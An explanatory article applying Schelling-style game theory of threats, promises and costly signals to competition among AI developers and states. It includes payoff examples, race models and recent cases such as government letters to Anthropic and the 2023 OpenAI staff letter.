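# Credible commitments and threats as tools for shaping how AI developers compete

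## What threats and promises are, and when they change a developer's choice

Credible commitments and threats are ways to change what someone else does by binding yourself in advance to a response. In AI, the target is usually a developer, meaning a company or state programme that builds the most capable systems, and the aim is usually to make it move more slowly or safely than it would under competitive pressure. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Late that day Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

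The question of why a target gives in to some threats and ignores others dates from the Cold War. Most of the vocabulary for it comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel Prize for his work in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

### The terms

A threat is a statement that one will harm the target if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a statement that one will benefit the target if it complies. Some threats need only be announced. For example, a company that says it will match a rival's price cut is probably describing what it would do anyway. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, was more interested in threats of acts that would also hurt the threatener. The threatener does not want to carry out such an act, either before or after the target acts, and threatens it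 only because a target who believes the threat will make the act unnecessary.

Promises matter wherever an agreement leaves somebody a reason to cheat. Schelling's example is a company's legal "right to be sued", which helps the company because nobody would lend to it if no court could hold it to its debts. AI developers who would like to slow down together have too little power to bind themselves in this way. In theory, any of them could slow down at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* for the Associated Press. But competition pushes each of them to keep going, so the industry's own proposals depend on other developers joining in and, to an extent, on government regulation.

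Threats also differ in their purpose. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an actor from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, is a threat meant to make an actor do something or stop what it is already doing. The two differ in who has to move first. Someone who deters prepares the threat and waits, ideally forever, while someone who compels has to start something that ends only when the target responds, and has to be able to bear it until then. Compellence therefore needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. The demand is also harder to state, since "stop where you are" is clear enough but "go back" doesn't specify how far.

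A government practises deterrence when it forbids developers to begin training runs above a certain size, and compellence when it orders a developer to halt a run or withdraw a model from sale. Since the leading developers are already competing hard, most demands that they slow down are at least partly compellent. "Slow down" leaves open by how much, just as "go back" leaves open how far. Lutnick's letter was also compellent, because Anthropic had to end access that its customers already had.

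Here, "coercion" covers both deterrence and compellence. Schelling used the word this way, as does War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a US Army War College podcast on his ideas. Some writers use "coercion" for compellence alone, so the success rates they report for it exclude deterrence.

Every threat carries an assurance, the promise that an actor who complies will not suffer the penalty anyway. "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a choice only if he believes that stopping will save him. Schelling thought people who mostly work on deterrence forget this, because in deterrence the target sees the assurance kept each day that he stays back and nobody shoots. Under compellence, the target has to trust that giving up one mile will not bring a demand for a second. A missing assurance can also provoke an attack, because an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever he does has more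 reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

Strategists also divide deterrence by method into punishment, which threatens to penalize an act, and denial, which threatens to make it fail. To deter an unlicensed training run, a government could threaten to fine the developer, which is punishment, or to cut off its chips so that the run cannot finish, which is denial. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling drew a slightly different distinction between coercion, which makes someone hand a thing over, and brute force, which simply takes it. If a developer drops a project because it expects sabotage to ruin it, the threat of denial has deterred it. Sabotage that comes whatever the developer decides is brute force, because the developer was given no choice.

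### A race between two developers

A simple game shows when threats and promises change a developer's decision. Two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Racing means giving up some safety to try to move faster than the rival. Each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These illustrative numbers represent how well each developer thinks it has done, counting both profit and safety.

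If the rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 in either case, so the developer does not need to guess what its rival will do. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion commentary, Kluth compares the rivalries between OpenAI and Anthropic and between the United States and China to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, because slowing down would be safer for everyone, but each side has to assume that the other could cheat.

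Now let a government punish racing. Call the loss to the racer F, and the probability that this loss follows racing q. Racing brings 4 − qF against a restrained rival and 1 − qF against a racing one, while holding back still brings 3 or 0. Restraint is the better choice against either move when

qF > 1.

With a penalty of 4, the developer's own payoffs look like this:

| Developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
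|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Race, F = 4, q = 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Race, F = 4, q = 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The threat deters racing if q, the probability that the developer is penalized for it, is 0.5. The same penalty fails at 0.2, because the break-even point is 0.25. It is easy for q to fall below that point, since it is the chance that anyone notices the racing multiplied by the chance that the government then acts. If inspectors catch half of all violations and the government punishes two in five of those, q is 0.2.

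Schelling derived the same rule for a threat that its maker carries out only with some probability. The target gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying the threat unpunished, and −X if punished. The threat works if the probability of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). Punishment lowers the target's payoff from 1 to −X, a loss of 1 + X, so the rule is again that probability times loss must exceed the gain of 1. For X = 3, the threshold is again 0.25.

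The 1 on the right-hand side is what a developer gains by racing, and it could be larger. Suppose the lone racer expected 10 instead of 4 because it hoped for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It would then gain 7 by racing against a restrained rival, and a penalty of 4 would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

Assurance enters the sum just as directly. Say that developers who hold back suffer the penalty too, with probability q′, because inspectors make mistakes, or the rule is vague, or the government treats compliance as an invitation to ask for more. Holding back now brings 3 − q′F or 0 − q′F, and the condition becomes

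(q − q′)F > 1.

If q′ is 0.3 in the example where the threat worked (F = 4 and q = 0.5), the left-hand side falls to 0.8 and both developers race again, even though the penalty is unchanged. If q′ equals q, no penalty is large enough to deter them. Schelling considered accidents of this kind, such as a watchdog that bites passers-by as well as trespassers, but he counted them as a cost to the threatener and did not adjust the target's threshold. A developer that expects to be punished even if it doesn't race has less reason to hold back.

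The same arithmetic applies to rewards. If a developer that holds back receives R with probability r, restraint is better when rR > 1. If racers sometimes receive the reward too, with probability r′, the condition becomes (r − r′)R > 1. The effects of threats and rewards add together. The threat that failed at q = 0.2 was worth 0.8, so adding a reward worth a little more than 0.2 would make restraint the better choice.

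When the threat works, each developer gets 3 and incurs no penalty, whereas without the threat each would get 1. This gain is one reason a company might ask to be threatened. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should have authority to block training runs and releases, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quoted his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." In the same article, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, since large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and start-ups cannot. We cannot tell from the game which of them is right, because an incumbent with either motive would make the same request.

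The payoffs may also be ordered differently. Kluth thinks the prisoner's dilemma may be too optimistic and prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and a crash is the worst outcome for both. If the payoff when both race were −5 instead of 1, holding back would already be the better response to a racing rival, but each developer might still race in the hope that the other would hold back. Kluth would like the United States and China to play a third game, Stag Hunt, in which cheating on a partner yields less than cooperating. The lone racer might then get 2, and a developer confident of its rival's restraint would need no penalty to hold back.

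Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a developer known for responsible practices attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and that its rivals then copy it. If so, the payoff of 4 overstates what a developer gets by racing alone, and the game is closer to a Stag Hunt. However, he is describing his own company's strategy, and his evidence is mostly about hiring. Formal race models extend these variations by letting the payoffs depend on who is ahead and how dangerous the technology is.

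### What threats and promises cost, and whether anyone would carry them out

In the game, a threat and a reward of the same expected size have the same effect on a developer's choice. They differ in when they burden the government. Schelling's rule is that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, and a threat when it fails. If both developers hold back for fear of F, the government has nothing to carry out. If they hold back for a reward, it owes each of them a reward worth more than 1 on average, and any money it offered beyond what was needed is wasted. A threat larger than needed wastes nothing, as long as it succeeds and the target doesn't find it too extreme to believe.

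Threats can also fail. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline in February 2026 to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its government contract. Officials also warned that they might designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government later did so over the limits Anthropic wanted on the use of its models, and a court fight followed, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Hegseth was demanding fewer restrictions, so threats can be used to discourage caution as well as to encourage it.

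The chance of failure is a reason to keep threats small. Schelling let a threat fail with probability P whatever its size, for instance because the threatener has misjudged the target. The threatener gains 1 if the threat succeeds and loses Y if he carries out the punishment. If he would punish with probability π after a failure, the threat is worth 1 − P − PπY to him. With P = 0.2 and Y = 8, a threat of certain punishment is worth −0.8, so he would do better to make no threat. At π = 0.3, still above the 0.25 needed to move the target in the earlier example, the threat is worth 0.32.

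So far q has been a given number, but it depends on what the punisher would choose to do. The government announces its threat, the developer races or holds back, and the government, if it sees racing, either punishes or backs down. Solving such a game starts with the last choice. Suppose the government would lose 3 by punishing, through lawsuits and the loss of a useful supplier, and 1 by backing down, through embarrassment. It would then back down if the developer raced. The developer can work this out, so it puts q at zero and races. If the government would instead lose 4 by backing down, it would punish racing. The developer knows this and holds back, because the penalty of 4 it would face is more than enough to deter it, and the government incurs neither loss.

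Game theorists call a set of plans subgame perfect when every player's planned move would be its best one at each point the game could reach, including points it would not reach if everyone followed the plans. In the first version of the story, the threat is empty because the government would not choose to carry it out, so the plans are not subgame perfect. They would count as stable without that requirement, because the threat makes the developer hold back, the government never has to act on it, and neither would gain by changing its plan alone. A threat is credible when the punisher would be better off carrying it out than backing down, and the target knows this. A promise is credible when the promiser would be better off keeping it than breaking it, and the recipient knows this.

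In practice the target has to estimate both costs, so q tends to lie between zero and one. Once a threat has failed, it no longer serves its purpose, and, as Schelling observed, the threatener and the target share an interest in finding a way out of it. A target that foresees this will look for loopholes before it decides. Nearly all the devices that make threats and promises believable, from statutes to public pledges, work by making it harder to back down or easier to punish.

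### Seven questions for any case

In real cases the payoffs are not given, but one can usually establish who demanded what and what happened next. Seven questions cover most of this, and Lutnick's letter illustrates how they work.

1. What did the sender demand? That Anthropic obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.
2. Of whom? Anthropic alone.
3. By when? Within 90 minutes, according to Mondaq.
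4. Under what penalty? Criminal and civil penalties under export-control law.
5. What would end the pressure? Here the letter was weak. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but he gave no basis for the restrictions and kept them in force "until further notice".
6. Did the target believe the threat? It seems so: Anthropic called the order disproportionate and obeyed it anyway.
7. Did conduct change? Yes, within hours, and by more than Lutnick had asked, since Anthropic shut out its American users too.

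Only the last of these bears directly on whether a threat worked, and it is the easiest to get wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model (pre-training is the first and longest stage of building one) by at least six weeks, to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision to hold itself to a higher safety standard. If a government had been demanding a slowdown that month, the delay would have looked just like compliance. In June, only hours passed between the letter and the shutdown, which leaves little room for another cause. Deterrence is harder to judge than either case, because when it succeeds the developer continues not to do something, and one has to know what it would otherwise have done.

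## How a threat or promise is made believable

In the game between a government and a developer, the threat was empty because the government would lose 3 by punishing and only 1 by backing down. The government can make its threat believable by changing either number before the developer chooses, which usually means giving up some freedom. Schelling described this idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

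### Ways to bind oneself

The simplest way to make a threat or promise believable is to remove the option of backing out. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it cannot retreat. A developer that promised not to train models above a certain size could give up its lease on spare computing capacity. It would then need months to gather enough chips to break its word, unless it could quickly rent them from someone else.

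An automatic penalty, such as a chip that switches itself off during an unlicensed training run, prevents the punisher from relenting. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written by Leskelä for the Center on Long-Term Risk, mainly covers bargaining among future AI systems, but many of its examples come from states and companies. Leskelä points out that a simple automatic mechanism is easy for outsiders to understand but copes badly with surprises. Unusual weather, for instance, has brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake. An automatic penalty for racing would raise q, the chance that a racer suffers it, but nobody could call it off after a false alarm.

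A sender can also delegate the response to someone with different incentives. Leskelä gives the example of a manager whose only job is to keep the company in its market, and who will therefore fight a new entrant even when a profit-minded owner would give way. Suppose a minister loses 3 by punishing a developer, because her department depends on its models, but only 1 by backing down. She could pass the decision to an independent regulator that also loses 1 by backing down but only 0.5 by punishing, and so would punish. But if the minister can overrule the regulator or replace its head, delegation gives the developer no more reason to believe the threat.

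Reputation makes a threat or promise more believable when others are watching. A government that backs down to one of five developers can expect the other four to test it, so it has more to lose than the single case. This effect weakens as the stakes rise. Leskelä notes that most actors would keep their promises while little is at stake, whatever they intend to do later, and that an actor who could wipe out its competitors expects fewer future dealings with them. If a developer thinks its next training run will bring a decisive strategic advantage, its record of keeping small promises is weak evidence that it will keep a promise about that run.

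Another device is to post a bond. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Buying the house at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. Developers could each deposit money with a trustee, who keeps it if an auditor finds that the depositor raced. The condition qF > 1 still applies, with F as the deposit, but the trustee already holds the money and doesn't have to win a lawsuit to collect it.

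Contracts suit promises better than threats. As Leskelä remarks, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. One developer could contract to share its safety tests with another, but no court would enforce a contract to sabotage a rival. Governments, however, can write threats into law. Schelling described negotiators whose position is firm because the legislature has limited what they may concede and will not meet again in time to change the law. A law that requires a regulator to suspend a developer's licence after a serious violation is therefore a more believable threat than one that only allows it to.

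If a promise is too large to trust, the parties can divide it into small steps. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they take turns paying small amounts, neither risks more than one payment, and cheating would end the exchange. Two developers might likewise pause for a month at a time instead of agreeing to a year, if each could check on the other before the next month began. If both knew which month was the last, neither would lose anything by cheating in it, so they would do better to leave the end date open.

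Small steps also help an actor evade a threat, which Schelling discussed as "salami tactics". A developer that exceeds a training limit by 2%, and later by another 2%, never commits a violation large enough to justify the penalty.

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" applies to penalties so damaging to the side imposing them that it would never do so on purpose. Neither superpower could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but either could take a step that might lead to one. Suppose a government would lose 20 by closing a developer whose systems it relies on, and 1 by backing down. It would never close the company deliberately, but it could refer the case to an independent prosecutor whom it cannot call off, with a 4% chance that the courts then close the company. The government's expected loss from the referral is 0.8, which is less than it would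 lose by backing down. If the developer would lose 50 from being closed, its expected loss from the referral is 2, which is more than the 1 it gains by racing. The threat works at any probability between 2% and 5%, because below 2% the developer would race anyway and above 5% the government would rather back down.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

So far we have assumed that the developer knows what the government stands to lose. Usually it has to guess, and a government that cares little about racing has a strong incentive to pretend that it cares a lot. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that a leader can use to show he is serious. Tying hands means setting up a penalty that he suffers only if he later backs down. Sinking costs means using up resources immediately, for example by mobilizing troops, that he cannot recover whatever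 happens next.

Suppose government A values a developer's restraint at 6 and government B values it at 2. Punishing a developer that races makes it show restraint, but lowers either government's payoff by 4. If the developer races and no one has sent a signal, A punishes it and gets 2, while B does nothing and gets 0. The developer does not know which government it faces. The table shows what each government gets if it spends money on a signal or makes a public pledge that would lower its payoff by 3 if broken.

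| Signal and result | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks 1, developer holds back | 5 | 1 |
| Sinks 3, developer holds back | 3 | −1 |
| Pledges, developer holds back | 6 | 2 |
| Pledges, developer races, government punishes | 2 | −2 |
| Pledges, developer races, government backs down | −3 | −3 |

Government A, which cares a lot, can distinguish itself from government B, which cares little, by spending between 2 and 4 on a signal. Spending 3, for example, is convincing because B would lose by spending that much even if the developer believed the signal. Spending 1 is not, because both governments would gladly spend that to get restraint. Above 4, A would do better to send no signal and simply punish.

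By contrast, a government that makes the pledge loses nothing if the developer holds back, so B may well make it too. But if the developer defies B after the pledge, B would rather punish and lose 2 than back down and lose 3. Because the pledge changes what B would do, the developer should believe it without knowing which government made it. B will decline to pledge only if it thinks the developer is more likely than not to race. If B lost only 1 by breaking the pledge, the pledge would not bind it.

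In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning they never incur or create the cost and then fail to respond. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. The example shows one source of that risk. If the developer races after B's pledge, B pays 4 to get something it values at 2. Real signals often combine the two kinds. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled mobilization as a step that costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning, and found that some leaders could then bluff.

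### Audience costs and their critics

For a pledge to be believable, somebody has to penalize the leader for breaking it. The mechanism usually proposed is an audience cost, the penalty a leader suffers at home or with partners for backing down from a public commitment. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon modelled a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and in which the penalty for backing down grows the longer the crisis lasts. A leader who keeps escalating shows that he is serious, or becomes serious because the penalty for retreat is now too large. The audience would be voters and allies for a government, and staff, customers and investors for an AI company.

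Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for this mechanism in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. One reason was that leaders avoided threats clear enough to prevent them from backing down. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that created a commitment the threatener did not already have. Leaders preferred to leave loopholes, as the Eisenhower administration did with its doctrine of responding to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who wants to retreat can also argue that the opponent's act was not the kind he had warned about, or that some minor measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, has already carried out the threat.

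Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had kept his word. They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for an empty threat. A public that wanted a hard line worried about national honour whether or not the leader had threatened anything. The authoritarian governments that received these threats did not see democratic politics the way the theory requires.

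Employees of an AI company who care about safety will object to a reckless release even if the company never promised to avoid one, so breaking a promise would add little to their opposition. Employees who mainly want to win will forgive a broken promise to pause. A pledge to pause "if the risks become unacceptable" would also let the company decide when that had happened.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes him as saying that, in the dozen great-power crises he studied, he could hardly identify one in which audience costs played much of a role. Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, accepts that leaders try not to commit themselves in public, but argues that they would have no reason to be so careful if backing down did them little harm. He finds only slim evidence for Trachtenberg's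 central claim, that opponents do not regard public statements as binding. His own example is the border dispute between India and China. After the opposition forced Nehru to publish his letters to the Chinese, the outcry led his government to refuse concessions. China concluded that India would not yield and attacked in 1962.

Even Snyder and Borghard give audience costs a secondary role when an angry public wants firmness, though only then, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A public pledge probably binds a leader most when the audience already wants what he has pledged.

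### Costly signals from governments and AI companies

A sender pays a sunk cost now, whatever happens, but pays a tied-hands cost later and only if it backs down. Quek noticed two other combinations. With an installment cost, the sender pays later whatever happens. With a reducible cost, it pays now but gets some of the value back if it carries out its threat. Building a nuclear base in an ally's country is a sunk cost, and running it, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year, is an installment cost. Installments are less certain than money already spent, because a later government can stop paying.

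Quek's example of a reducible cost comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy evacuated the families of US personnel from the Guantánamo base. The evacuation made a war less costly to fight, though it did not improve his chances of winning one. A government that planned to blacklist a developer could similarly move its own departments to another supplier first. In the example with governments A and B, suppose A incurs 3 of the punishment's cost of 4 in advance. If the developer races anyway, A still ends up with 2. If A had instead spent the 3 on something useless, it would end up with −1.

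The 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied these four categories to AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the report.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it backs down | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
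| Sunk | Now | Licensing and registration rules, testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now, partly offset by later actions | More interpretable models, work on AI standards |

A licensing rule reveals less about a government's intentions than a testing facility the government has paid for, because much of the rule's cost falls on the companies that need licences and the government can repeal it.

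The report's company examples are the system card OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks, and Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found the delay more convincing because Anthropic gave up revenue, and because the launch of ChatGPT a few months before GPT-4 had overshadowed the caution in OpenAI's card. CSET warns more generally that a sender's signals can contradict one another.

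Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding a model back or the model isn't ready. Anthropic's restraint was easier to see in April 2026. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose cyber capabilities it considered too dangerous for broad release, and gave access only to selected technology partners. The card is good evidence that the model existed, but much weaker evidence of how much revenue Anthropic gave up or what it would do if a rival released something similar.

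### The OpenAI staff letter

Toner was a director of OpenAI when her report came out. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reportedly complained to her about the comparison with Anthropic. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him.

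Threats of mass resignation are usually hard to believe, because people who resign lose their salaries. But Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new research group, and the letter said Microsoft had assured OpenAI's staff of jobs there. A Microsoft executive added publicly that it would match their pay. Suppose an employee would normally lose 5 by quitting and 2 by staying under the old board. She would stay, so the board could ignore her signature. If Microsoft's offer reduces her loss from quitting to 1, she would leave, and the board could predict that without guessing how angry she is.

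The staff gave up nothing for the offer, so it was not a costly signal. The offer made their threat believable by making it easy to carry out, much as a reducible cost does. Quek's comparison is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed.

By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The letter had demanded that all four go. Investors were also pressing the board, so we cannot say how much the letter contributed. But the case raises doubts about relying on a company's board to slow it down, since directors can dismiss a chief executive but cannot stop the staff from doing the same work for another company.

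### Commitments that nobody sees, and commitments that collide

None of these devices works if the target does not know about it. Leskelä mentions automatic nuclear controls that the Soviet Union presumably built to guarantee retaliation but hardly told outsiders about. Such a system could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it.

The target must also expect the sender to notice a violation. A month-by-month pause gives little protection if each side learns a year later that the other cheated, and experts disagree about how well states can observe each other's AI projects. CSET stresses that letting inspectors in would help but could also reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Leskelä points out that the target of a threat may prefer not to look at proof that it is binding, whereas someone who stands to gain from a promise will gladly examine such proof.

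Visible commitments may still end badly if both sides make them. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once they crash. In the earlier race with Chicken payoffs, each developer gets 3 if both hold back and −5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer can bind itself to racing before it learns whether the other has done so, and holds back if it doesn't bind itself. If x is the chance that the rival has bound itself, a developer's expected payoff is 4(1 − x) − 5x if it binds itself and 3(1 − x) if it doesn't, so binding is better only if x is below 1/6. If both developers think the chance is lower than that, both will bind themselves and get −5.

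Fearon's model of audience costs has the same danger, because both leaders can lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is. Slantchev adds that crises between two leaders with high audience costs may be the most likely to end in war. However, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates these costs for individual countries, finds that higher costs would make the world more peaceful on balance. Higher costs make a state more willing to start disputes, but they also discourage other states from starting disputes with it.

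A threat is less dangerous when made in private, because the target can give way without its own public watching, but the sender then has no audience to hold it to its word. The wording of a promise also matters. If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, neither has to go first, and both can keep racing without breaking their promises. Promising to pause on the same day as each other lets them keep their promises by pausing together.

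## Race models: when restraint is in a developer's own interest

In the basic two-developer game, the payoff from racing was, by assumption, 1 higher than the payoff from restraint, whatever the rival did. In race models, this advantage depends on the size of a developer's lead, the value of coming first and the damage an accident would do. In some of them, the advantage disappears if the rival holds back. A developer will then hold back without the threat of a penalty if it has good reason to think its rival is doing the same.

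### Leads, enmity and information

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in their model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in adapting the model. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

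Suppose one team leads by Δ and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety level s, the probability that its win avoids disaster, the other team can narrowly overtake it by choosing s − Δ, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity toward the leader. It will stay behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is only 0.1, and a disaster is 90% likely. Halving enmity would double the safety level. A believable promise to share the winnings reduces enmity, and so makes the race safer without penalizing anyone.

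Information about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have full enmity towards each other and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, mostly because teams that learn they are level drop nearly all their precautions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that such information can also lower the risk, since states that learn they are far apart can race less intensely. An inspection that shows only whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit avoids some of the danger of revealing capabilities.

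### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economically or militarily important thinking. Each country chooses a baseline speed or an accelerated one, and the model leaves out safety levels. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

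Against a slow rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the left-hand side is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country does better by going slowly against a slow rival. But it still does better by accelerating against a fast one, because the rival's choice has already imposed the loss of 3 on both of them. Both going slowly and both racing are then stable outcomes, meaning that neither country would gain by changing its choice alone.

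The second case is a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt, in which each side races only because it fears that the other will. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), and Young, in *Who's Driving?* (2025), argue that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has this form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their reasoning as follows: a race makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so rational states would hold back together. In RAND's terms, they think c is very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If it would not, A − B, the other side of the inequality, would be small. Either argument, if correct, would be enough to make holding back together rational.

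In the prisoner's dilemma above, restraint becomes stable only if an outsider adds an expected penalty for racing, or reward for restraint, worth more than 1. In the trust dilemma, a country will show restraint without a penalty or reward if it has good reason to believe its rival will too.

Rivals can also threaten each other. Abraham and colleagues let the race run over many rounds, with AGI arriving in any round with probability 1 − p, and each country threatens to accelerate for good if the other ever does. The threat is credible, because accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Leaving aside what AI earns in the meantime, restraint is stable if

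(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

A country that cheats is ahead only until the other responds, so its head start matters only if AGI arrives in that round. In the example with a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, restraint becomes stable once p exceeds 0.5. The threat therefore works only while AGI is probably more than one round away. It also requires each country to notice quickly when the other accelerates. Cheating would be more tempting if a country earned extra revenue by accelerating while the other held back.

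### Four situations between two states

Roussel and colleagues combine both dilemmas in one model and add differences in capability. They argue in their preprint that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call for a prohibition.

Each of the two states either pauses, with safety 1, or races, with safety 0.85. If the winner raced, the chance of catastrophe is therefore 15%, a figure the preprint bases on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. C is the harm from losing control, and it can exceed 1, which would make a catastrophe worse than a safe win is good.

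If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty. This probability is 50% when there is no gap and rises with the lead. Racing while the other state does not has the same effect as 0.15 of extra capability, so at equal capability and σ = 0.1, the state that races wins 82% of the time.

Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. It does better to pause against a rival that pauses if

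C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P) − 1,

and against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

The second threshold is higher, because a state that pauses while its rival races will probably lose and may suffer the catastrophe anyway. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C for the four situations:

| Situation | Stable outcome | Equal capability | Frontrunner leads by 0.2 |
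|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not arise | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Threats matter most in Preemption. At equal capability and C = 1, racing is worth 0.07 more than pausing if the rival pauses, and 0.22 more if the rival races. An expected penalty for racing a little above 0.22 would make both states pause, whatever each expected the other to do. A penalty of 0.1 would make pausing the better reply only to a rival that pauses, which would turn Preemption into Trust.

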